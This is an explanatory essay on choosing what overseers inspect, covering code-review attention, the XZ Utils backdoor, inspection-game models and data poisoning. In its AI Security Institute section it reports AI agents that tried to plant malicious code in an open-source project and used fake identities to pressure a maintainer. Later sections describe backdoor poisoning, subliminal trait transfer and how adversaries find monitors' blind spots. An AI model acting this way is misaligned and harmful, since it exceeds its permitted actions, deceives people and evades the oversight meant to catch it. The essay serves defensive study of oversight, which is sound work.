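Rahman and colleagues studied how the number of files in a change relates to review comments, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file in a change lowered a given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7%. A file with a 20% chance of a comment in a two-file change would have a 9% chance in a 12-file change and less than a 2% chance in a 32-file change. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a reviewer who writes two comments on every change will cover a smaller share of a long one. Reviewers can also read a file without commenting on it.

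The share of files that later needed bug fixes fell and then rose as changes got larger. It was above 60% for changes of two or three files, 35% for changes of ten, and above 59% for changes of more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes leave reviewers without enough context. However, this measure counts more than half of all files as faulty, so it probably includes a good deal of ordinary maintenance and is weak evidence against keeping changes small.

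Evidence on security flaws is more relevant to an adversary. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of nine factors that distinguished the two groups, the best predictor was the number of folders a change touched, and reviewers missed more when it touched more folders. An AI agent can write 1,000 lines in minutes, but Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that a change of that size is usually too large and that 100 lines is usually reasonable.

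### How people review code written by AI

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) tallies who reviewed 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in popular GitHub projects. It also compares AI-written and human-written changes within the same projects.

| Recorded review | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
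|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| A person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. The low overall figure in the first column comes from the remaining projects, where a person took part in reviewing only about 10% of all AI-written changes (calculated by subtraction). Some of these may be one-person projects whose owner directs the agent and sees no point in leaving a comment. Duma and colleagues could not count silent reading, so the true share of changes that a person looked at is higher in every column.

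The content of human comments differed more. About 26% of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. The rest included brief notes such as "thanks" as well as real criticism.

A long discussion of a code change is weak evidence of human scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written changes, yet projects merged all five agents' changes faster on average. Some reviewers do put more effort into AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI.

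Review has also become more common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with AI-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so by February 2026. Projects that still skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

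This is a sensible way to save time if mistakes in tests are low-risk, as they usually are. An adversary could use the same figures to find where reviewers are least likely to read a harmful file.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system. The project depended mainly on one maintainer, Lasse Collin.

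In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements. The next year, other accounts complained about slow releases and pressed Collin to accept more help. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first change that Jia Tan merged alone to December 2022, which suggests that Collin had shared his authority over the project by then. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, effective work under that name.

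In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Most of the malicious code was in the project's test files. The version containing the backdoor came out in late February.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later, though he was not reviewing XZ and did not consider himself a security researcher. He had noticed that remote logins on some Debian systems were using a lot of processor time and traced the slowdown to XZ. He reported it on March 29 in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The compromised version had not spread widely and did no damage, according to O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source*.

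Inattention explains only part of this case. O'Reilly points out that attackers usually try to slip something past a maintainer, but this one became a maintainer. Jia Tan could therefore approve the backdoor without relying on an inattentive reviewer.

That authority came from Collin's trust, which was mistaken but not careless. Two years of good work is more evidence than many volunteers offer, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such a contributor is hard to tell apart from an honest enthusiast. Collin was also overworked, which made him more likely to trust the contributor. A project with several active maintainers could have answered complaints about slow releases without promoting a stranger. Participants in an industry meeting summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) also blamed the reliance on one main maintainer.

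Inattention mattered more afterwards, when thousands of outsiders could have examined the code. Even then, most of them would probably have found nothing wrong in the test files. Patrakov (2024) noted in a mailing list reply that the material there was disguised, so a reader would have seen what looked like ordinary test data. The disguise makes this closer to a case of hidden content than of content that reviewers skipped.

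The release archive was a low-attention channel. Freund found that one part of the backdoor was in the archives but not in the public source code. Anyone could have compared the two, but it seems that nobody reported the difference for five weeks. More careful outsiders might have found the backdoor sooner within those five weeks, but they could have done little about the two years before them.

Freund's discovery is also weak evidence about how many other backdoors exist. He found this one because it slowed down logins, and a better-made one might not have.

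### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) without being told to target one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge and open internet access, and had switched off the model developers' misuse filters.

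AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of the challenge across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

In that effort, the agent proposed the malicious change and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Reuters (2026) identified the person who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was looking for projects to contribute to. Two accounts controlled by the agent insisted that Demir was wrong, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked his suspicions with an AI chatbot and stood firm.

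AISI says human review helped limit the damage and that its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. But it adds that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir had no duty to look at the change and came across it by chance. The maintainer rejected it after his warning, so nobody knows what would have happened without him. One rejection can't show how often reviewers would catch such an attempt.

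The reviewers also had an easier task than anyone watching XZ, because an unfamiliar account had proposed the change in public and they could reject it without doubting a colleague. The agent was active from July 25 to 28, whereas Jia Tan spent years earning trust.

AISI's staff were not watching the agents' actions in real time. They learned of the attempt when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to add monitoring that can block actions during a test and to tighten limits on internet access.

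The test conditions make the incident a poor guide to everyday use. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, though it also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

A follow-up suggests that more than one model behaves this way. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models similar challenges in a simulation with no real targets and with cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outside projects more often than two earlier models did. In some attempts it submitted harmless contributions first, as Jia Tan had done. The researchers think awareness of being in a simulation may explain some of this, but they still conclude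 that defences beyond the model's own training are increasingly critical.

The XZ attack was difficult partly because it required patience. A person has to spend two years making useful contributions to one project, while someone running many AI agents could have them do the same for hundreds of projects at once.

### Reproducible builds, release checks and second reviewers

Some remedies reduce how much anyone has to read. A *build* turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run, and someone can tamper with this step and leave the source looking clean. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a recorded date, so developers have to remove those differences first. Independent volunteers can then build the program and compare short digital fingerprints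 of the results. If the fingerprints differ, they know something is wrong without inspecting the program.

Matching fingerprints show only that people started from the same material. If that material is a tampered archive, everyone gets the same tampered program and the fingerprints still match. The build tools can also be corrupt. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made this problem famous in the 1980s, and it came up again at the industry meeting.

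Imtiaz and Williams built a tool that addresses the archive problem by comparing each release with its public source. It finds the version of the source that the release should have come from and lists any files or lines that exist only in the release. This check could have flagged the part of the XZ backdoor that was missing from the public source.

Flagging every update that contains a file absent from the public source would produce many false alarms. One study found that 20.1% of updates contained at least one such file, often because software had generated it. A company that installs 500 updates a year would get about 100 flags, nearly all of them harmless, and its staff might soon start dismissing them, as doctors often do with drug alerts. Projects can reduce the number of flags by having an automated system assemble releases from the public source, so that unexplained files are unusual.

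Requiring a second reviewer limits what one person can do alone. SLSA, an industry standard for software security, included a rule that two people must agree to every change. Imtiaz and Williams explain that checking whether a project's changes meet this rule can protect users if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account or a maintainer turns malicious. The table compares the three remedies, assuming a project applies each one properly.

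| Where the harmful material enters | Reproducible build | Release compared with source | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the build | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| In the release archive only | Detects it only if someone builds from the public source | Detects it | Misses it |
| In the public source, from one trusted maintainer | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the reviewer recognises it |
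| In the public source, with the adversary controlling both reviewers | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The test files in XZ belong in the third row. The second reviewer would probably have been Collin, who was short of time, trusted Jia Tan and would have been looking at data that no one could read by eye. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes adding tests of how a package behaves when run in isolation. Such tests are closer to how Freund found the backdoor, and they don't depend on anyone recognising harmful material in a file.

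Users were already complaining that XZ's releases were slow. Requiring a second person to review every change would have slowed them further unless someone also provided that reviewer.

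## How to choose what to inspect

Most organisations can't have a second person read every command, email and file, so they have to choose which ones to inspect. The choice has to allow for an adversary who can learn what is inspected and act through what isn't.

### The inspection game

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources and a violator each choose where to act. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic version by Dresher. It mentions arms control as an application, where an inspector can make only a few checks on whether a country is following a treaty.

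A simple version fits an overseer with several channels. Getting harmful content through a channel is worth v to the adversary. The overseer inspects each item there with probability q and, for now, recognises every harmful item they inspect. By using that channel, the adversary can expect to gain

v × (1 − q)

and so picks the channel where this number is largest. The overseer wants to make the largest number as small as possible.

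Suppose three channels are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the overseer can only read one fully or divide the same effort among them.

| Attention to each channel | Left in the first | Left in the second | Left in the third | Adversary's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

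The third row is the best the overseer can do. It makes the first two channels equally attractive, so moving attention from one to the other would give the adversary a better target. To reduce the value of each channel to V, the overseer must read 1 − V/10 of the first and 1 − V/6 of the second. These shares must add up to 1, so V = 3.75. The overseer doesn't read the third channel because it is worth only 2 to the adversary even when unread.

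That changes if the third channel becomes more valuable, as email footers did when AI assistants began to act on them. If its value rises from 2 to 5, the best division becomes 57%, 29% and 14%, and the adversary can expect 4.29.

The overseer also has to choose at random. A fixed schedule that covers the first channel on five days out of eight and the second on the other three gives the right percentages, but an adversary who learns the schedule can attack the first channel on a day when nobody reads it and gain the full 10.

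The best division depends on how many attacks the adversary can make. An adversary who can attack all three channels at once gains 9.5 against the mix in the third row, but only 8 if the overseer always reads the first channel. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) covers attackers who can attack several locations, and inspectors who detect attacks better in some than in others. It multiplies the chance of an attack at each location by the chance of missing it, then adds up the results.

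Poor detection can matter more than the division of attention. If the overseer recognises 80% of the harmful items they read, the best mix leaves 4.5 instead of 3.75. If they recognise only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, their best option is to put all their attention on the first channel, which still leaves 8.64.

### Whether to sample where people look least

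Sending inspectors to the channels nobody reads can backfire badly, even if adversaries go there. In the last row of the table, the overseer puts all their attention on the least valuable channel and leaves the most valuable one unmonitored.

However, proposals usually add sampling to the reading people already do. Suppose people habitually read 90%, 10% and 0% of the same three channels. The adversary can then expect 1 from the first, 5.4 from the second and 2 from the third. The organisation now hires someone who can read half of one channel.

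If this person samples the third channel, where people look least, the adversary still gets 5.4 from the second. If they sample the second instead, coverage there rises to 60% and the adversary's best result falls to 2.4. A little more attention to the second channel would reduce the adversary's result there to what the third offers, and the organisation should then divide any extra effort between the two.

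The rule is therefore to inspect the channels that leave the most room for harm, measured by multiplying a channel's value by the share of it that nobody checks. These are often the channels people read least, but a half-read channel that carries payments can be more dangerous than an unread one that carries newsletters.

Applying the rule requires two numbers that few organisations have. The first is how much of each channel people read. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers take longer over more complex work, and whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. These signs would help, though a reviewer who knows about them can fake a longer review by leaving the window open.

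The other number is what each channel is worth to an adversary, which an overseer can easily misjudge. Suppose the third channel is worth 8 because an AI assistant acts on its contents, but the overseer believes it is worth 2 and never reads it. The mix that the overseer thinks is best then lets the adversary gain 8 by attacking that channel. Moving a tenth of the overseer's attention there would lower this only to 7.2, but it would give an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20 attacks, which would show the overseer that the estimate was wrong.

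If the estimate was right after all, the precaution raises the adversary's best result from 3.75 to 4.13. That is a small increase to accept for a chance to discover that the organisation has seriously misjudged a channel. This chance is probably the best argument for sampling neglected channels, since a small sample stops few attacks.

### What happens when the adversary has something to lose

So far the adversary has lost nothing when an attack fails. Inspection can also deter attacks if the adversary loses something when caught. Suppose it loses 12, perhaps through dismissal or prosecution. Reading 45% of the first channel, 33% of the second and 14% of the third would then make attacks on all three unprofitable. These shares add up to about 93%, so the same overseer who could only limit the damage before can now remove the incentive to attack. The overseer now has to read some of the third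 channel, because otherwise it would be the only safe place to attack.

In the standard inspection game, described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), an offender gains g from a crime and incurs a penalty p if an inspector is there. The offender loses on average when the inspection rate exceeds g/p. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, that threshold is 20%.

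Oddly, the model also implies that when both sides choose freely, the crime rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, not on the penalty. A harsher penalty lets inspectors do less work but does not change the crime rate.

An inspector can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance. According to *Recursive Inspection Games*, a violator facing an inspector who has committed to the right random strategy will obey the rules as long as inspections remain. Suppose two days are left, the inspector has one visit, and the violator can see whether it has happened. If a successful violation gains 1 and a discovered one loses 1, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability only 1/3, because using the visit early leaves the second day open.

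An AI agent that can see how many reviews its overseer has left could exploit the same weakness. Deterrence also may not work against an AI agent or an anonymous stranger sending emails. A stranger whose message fails can send another, and it isn't clear what would penalize an AI agent. Overseers should probably plan to stop such attacks rather than deter them.

### Unpredictable patrols and audits

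Some organisations already randomise their inspections. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints and which terminals to patrol with dogs. It chooses at random but gives more weight to places where an attack would do more damage, as an inspector should in the inspection game. Attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the program prevents any, but its use does show that a busy organisation can follow a randomised schedule.

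Financial auditors work under a similar rule. International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud, requires some unpredictability in what they test, when they test it and how thoroughly, because employees who know the usual procedures can hide fraud more easily. The standard's guidance suggests visiting different locations, arriving unannounced and testing accounts that would normally be too small or too low-risk to examine.

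This last suggestion comes close to sampling where people look least. But under the standard, it supplements a risk-based audit that already covers the large and high-risk accounts, and auditors aren't supposed to neglect those accounts to make surprise checks on minor ones.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested how people with something to hide respond to inspection. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that had just received money to surface a road. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The others kept the usual audit chance of about 4%.

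After construction, engineers dug samples from each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported spending.

About 27.7% of the spending on the main road items was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though the estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 depending on the method and on which spending he included. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

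Nearly a fifth of the money went missing even though an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually incomplete receipts or skipped procedures rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, reducing the missing share to about 6%. Officials who had more to lose responded more strongly, as the inspection game predicts.

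People also shifted their behaviour to areas that the auditors didn't check. The auditors examined the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. On average, 30% of households got paid work on the project. In audited villages, this likelihood rose by about 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and about 14 points for relatives of the project's head. The relatives may have been better or more trustworthy workers, but Olken finds some evidence that the jobs were favours.

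The theft followed a similar pattern. Villages reported prices close to market prices, and the whole gap came from quantities. Anyone can ask what a load of gravel costs, but checking how much gravel is in a finished road requires digging it up.

Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with a near-certain one, and announced the audits in advance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well random audits with a 20% chance would work, or whether surprise helps. It is better evidence that inspection changes behaviour and shifts some of it elsewhere.

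Official inspection may also lead other people to stop watching. Olken invited hundreds of people in some villages to the meetings where officials explained their spending, with little overall effect. A later paper, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), builds on his experiment and finds that such measures did reduce missing money, but only in villages without an audit. If inspection does have this effect, an organisation that announces a new inspection programme should check whether its employees are now reading less.

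### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include certain systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

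- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must also separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

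These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those in education, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

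Article 14 does not address which inputs or outputs a person should read, how to choose a sample, or how much work one overseer can handle. Its duty to enable monitoring for anomalies might imply that someone should look in neglected places. But a company could satisfy most of the article's list with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, even if the overseer never reads some of the decisions they are able to override.

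The provision on automation bias has a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires providers only to enable awareness of the bias, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation has a separate duty to appoint competent overseers. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine usually requires knowing the right decision.

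Awareness alone is unlikely to help much, since urging Mackworth's participants to stay alert had no effect. More specific rules could still follow. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and on the duties of organisations that use AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk and that guidelines on compliance are to follow.

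### How much a random sample can catch

Random sampling is better at catching harm that happens often than harm that happens once. If k actions are harmful and an overseer inspects a random share q of all actions, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table assumes that the overseer recognises every harmful action they inspect.

| Harmful actions | Chance of finding at least one by inspecting 2% | Share to inspect for a 95% chance |
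|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

If an overseer inspects the same percentage of actions, twenty bad ones are about as easy to find among a million as among 10,000. But inspecting 2% of a million actions means checking 20,000, compared with 200 for 10,000 actions, so a larger volume takes more work without giving more protection.

Finding one of the 20 actions also doesn't stop the others. An overseer who inspects 2% of actions will catch, on average, 0.4 of the 20. Sampling protects much better if a single discovery leads to a full investigation, which would often be possible when one employee or AI agent was responsible for all 20.

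Sampling can therefore catch an embezzler who takes a little every week or an AI agent that regularly cuts corners, but it can't be relied on to catch an agent that needs to leak a password only once.

### Poisoned training data

The training text for AI models is an extreme case, because there is far more of it than people could read and anyone can add to it by publishing on the web. *Data poisoning* means planting documents in this text to change how the model behaves. One aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

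*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

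With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their proportion, when the researchers trained an existing model further to make it obey harmful requests after a trigger.

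Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned. Someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. To have a 50% chance, they would have to read about 277,000, which would take more than two years of full-time work at one document a minute.

The finding covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened as the model trained on more clean text. A careful reader would also notice a document that turns into gibberish, and an automated filter probably would too, but a subtler attack could look less strange.

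Filtering doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *TARE* (2026), a paper on the costs of defending against backdoors, points out that if a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker can submit ten times as many, which means 2,500 instead of 250. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker can submit 25,000. The paper treats the cost of an extra document as negligible.

That assumption looks too strong for at least one route. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies comments on web pages. A site's owner may barely read these comments, but they can end up in training data along with the page. The paper estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of surviving collection and filtering, so an attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. This is feasible for someone with automated accounts, but a further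 filter that removed 99% of planted comments would raise the number to about 19 million pages. Filters can therefore make an attack much harder, while having people review a few thousand randomly chosen documents would hardly affect it.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

Sometimes even reading everything would not be enough. *Subliminal learning* occurs when one model picks up a trait from another by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the model chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

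Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried the same with ordinary sentences. They told a model to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase statements about unrelated subjects, such as software updates. An AI judge rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. A second judge disagreed with the first on only about 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted.

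After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, a copy of the model preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The difference was 11 points for eagles and much smaller for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been due to chance. The effect on dolphins was nearly as strong when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins.

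A careful reader would find nothing wrong with these sentences, because the signal lies in patterns of wording that a person can't recognise. More attention doesn't help, so this isn't a low-attention channel in the usual sense. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies through numbers, so the problem isn't limited to harmless traits such as a fondness for dolphins. But the clearest results involve copies of the same model, and evidence for transfer between different models is mixed.

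Software may detect what readers can't, though researchers still disagree about how well. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that standard checks of the text would miss the signal, but they found traces of it in how the data would change the model during training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without making the model worse at its task. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it does not work reliably.

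Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits, instead of inspecting the data itself. A developer might then have to test a handful of models rather than millions of sentences. This works only if the records are accurate and the tests bring out the trait.

### Machines that read everything

An automated check can read every item, so an adversary can't escape it by choosing a channel that people skip. When attacks are chosen without knowledge of the check, it usually catches far more of them than a person reading a sample would. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester study, whereas someone who reads 2% of commands can't catch more than 2%.

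But a check that reads everything applies the same judgement everywhere. As with double reading, a second check adds little if it misses the same attacks, and a similar model trained on similar data is likely to miss them. An adversary who can experiment will look for attacks that both checks miss and use only those, so the average catch rate is a poor measure of the remaining protection.

Human sampling is useful because people tend to make different mistakes from the machine, although the overlap between Anthropic's testers and classifier suggests that this isn't always true. If an adversary has found the machine's blind spot and uses it 20 times, a person who inspects a random 2% of the approved actions has up to a 33% chance of seeing at least one. The sample should come from the actions the machine approved, since nobody else will check them. Very few of these will be harmful, which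 makes the harmful ones easier to miss (the low-prevalence effect), so seeded test items may be needed to keep the reviewer alert.

A random sample also measures how well the machine works. If a careful reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen approvals and finds nothing harmful, the true rate of harm among approvals is probably below 1%. That would reassure an organisation worried about common mistakes, but if the machine approves 10,000 actions a day, up to 100 of them could still be harmful.

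Reviewers can draw this sample after the work is finished, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such retrospective audits and suggest comparing an agent's own summary with the raw log of its actions. This comparison would reveal an agent that misreports its actions, as long as the agent can't alter the log.

### Closing channels and making actions reversible

An overseer can also reduce how much an adversary can gain from a channel, instead of having people read more of it. In the earlier example, people habitually read 90%, 10% and 0% of three channels, and half a channel's worth of extra reading cut the adversary's best result from 5.4 to 2.4. Closing the second channel would cut it to 2 with no extra reading.

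Closing a channel means stopping anything from acting on its contents. An email program could remove footers and quoted messages before an AI assistant sees them. A software project could refuse generated files from contributors and produce those files itself. Closing a channel also blocks its legitimate uses, since a quoted message may contain the order number that the assistant needs. Organisations should therefore look first for channels that are dangerous and seldom useful. The adversary may also move to another channel, as some of the Indonesian officials may have done when they gave jobs to relatives, so the overseer has to reassess the remaining risks after each closure.

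Some channels are too useful to close, but an organisation can make their effects reversible. A deleted file does little harm if a backup exists, and holding a payment for a day gives someone a chance to cancel it. Delay matters especially for groups of AI agents that work faster than people can follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

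Reversibility also makes sampling more effective, because the overseer gets more than one chance to find a harmful change. Suppose such a change stays in place, its damage can still be undone after a month, and an overseer inspects a fresh random 2% of all changes every day. The chance of finding it in time is then 45% over 30 days, compared with 2% if the overseer had only the first day.

Some harm can't be undone. A company can't reset a leaked medical record the way it can a leaked password. Poisoned training data is also hard to undo. Developers save copies of a model during training and could in principle return to one from before the attack, but *TARE* calculates that if 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the data, the first will appear, on average, when training is 0.4% complete. Returning to a clean copy would therefore mean restarting almost from the beginning, and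 the developer would first have to know that the model was poisoned.
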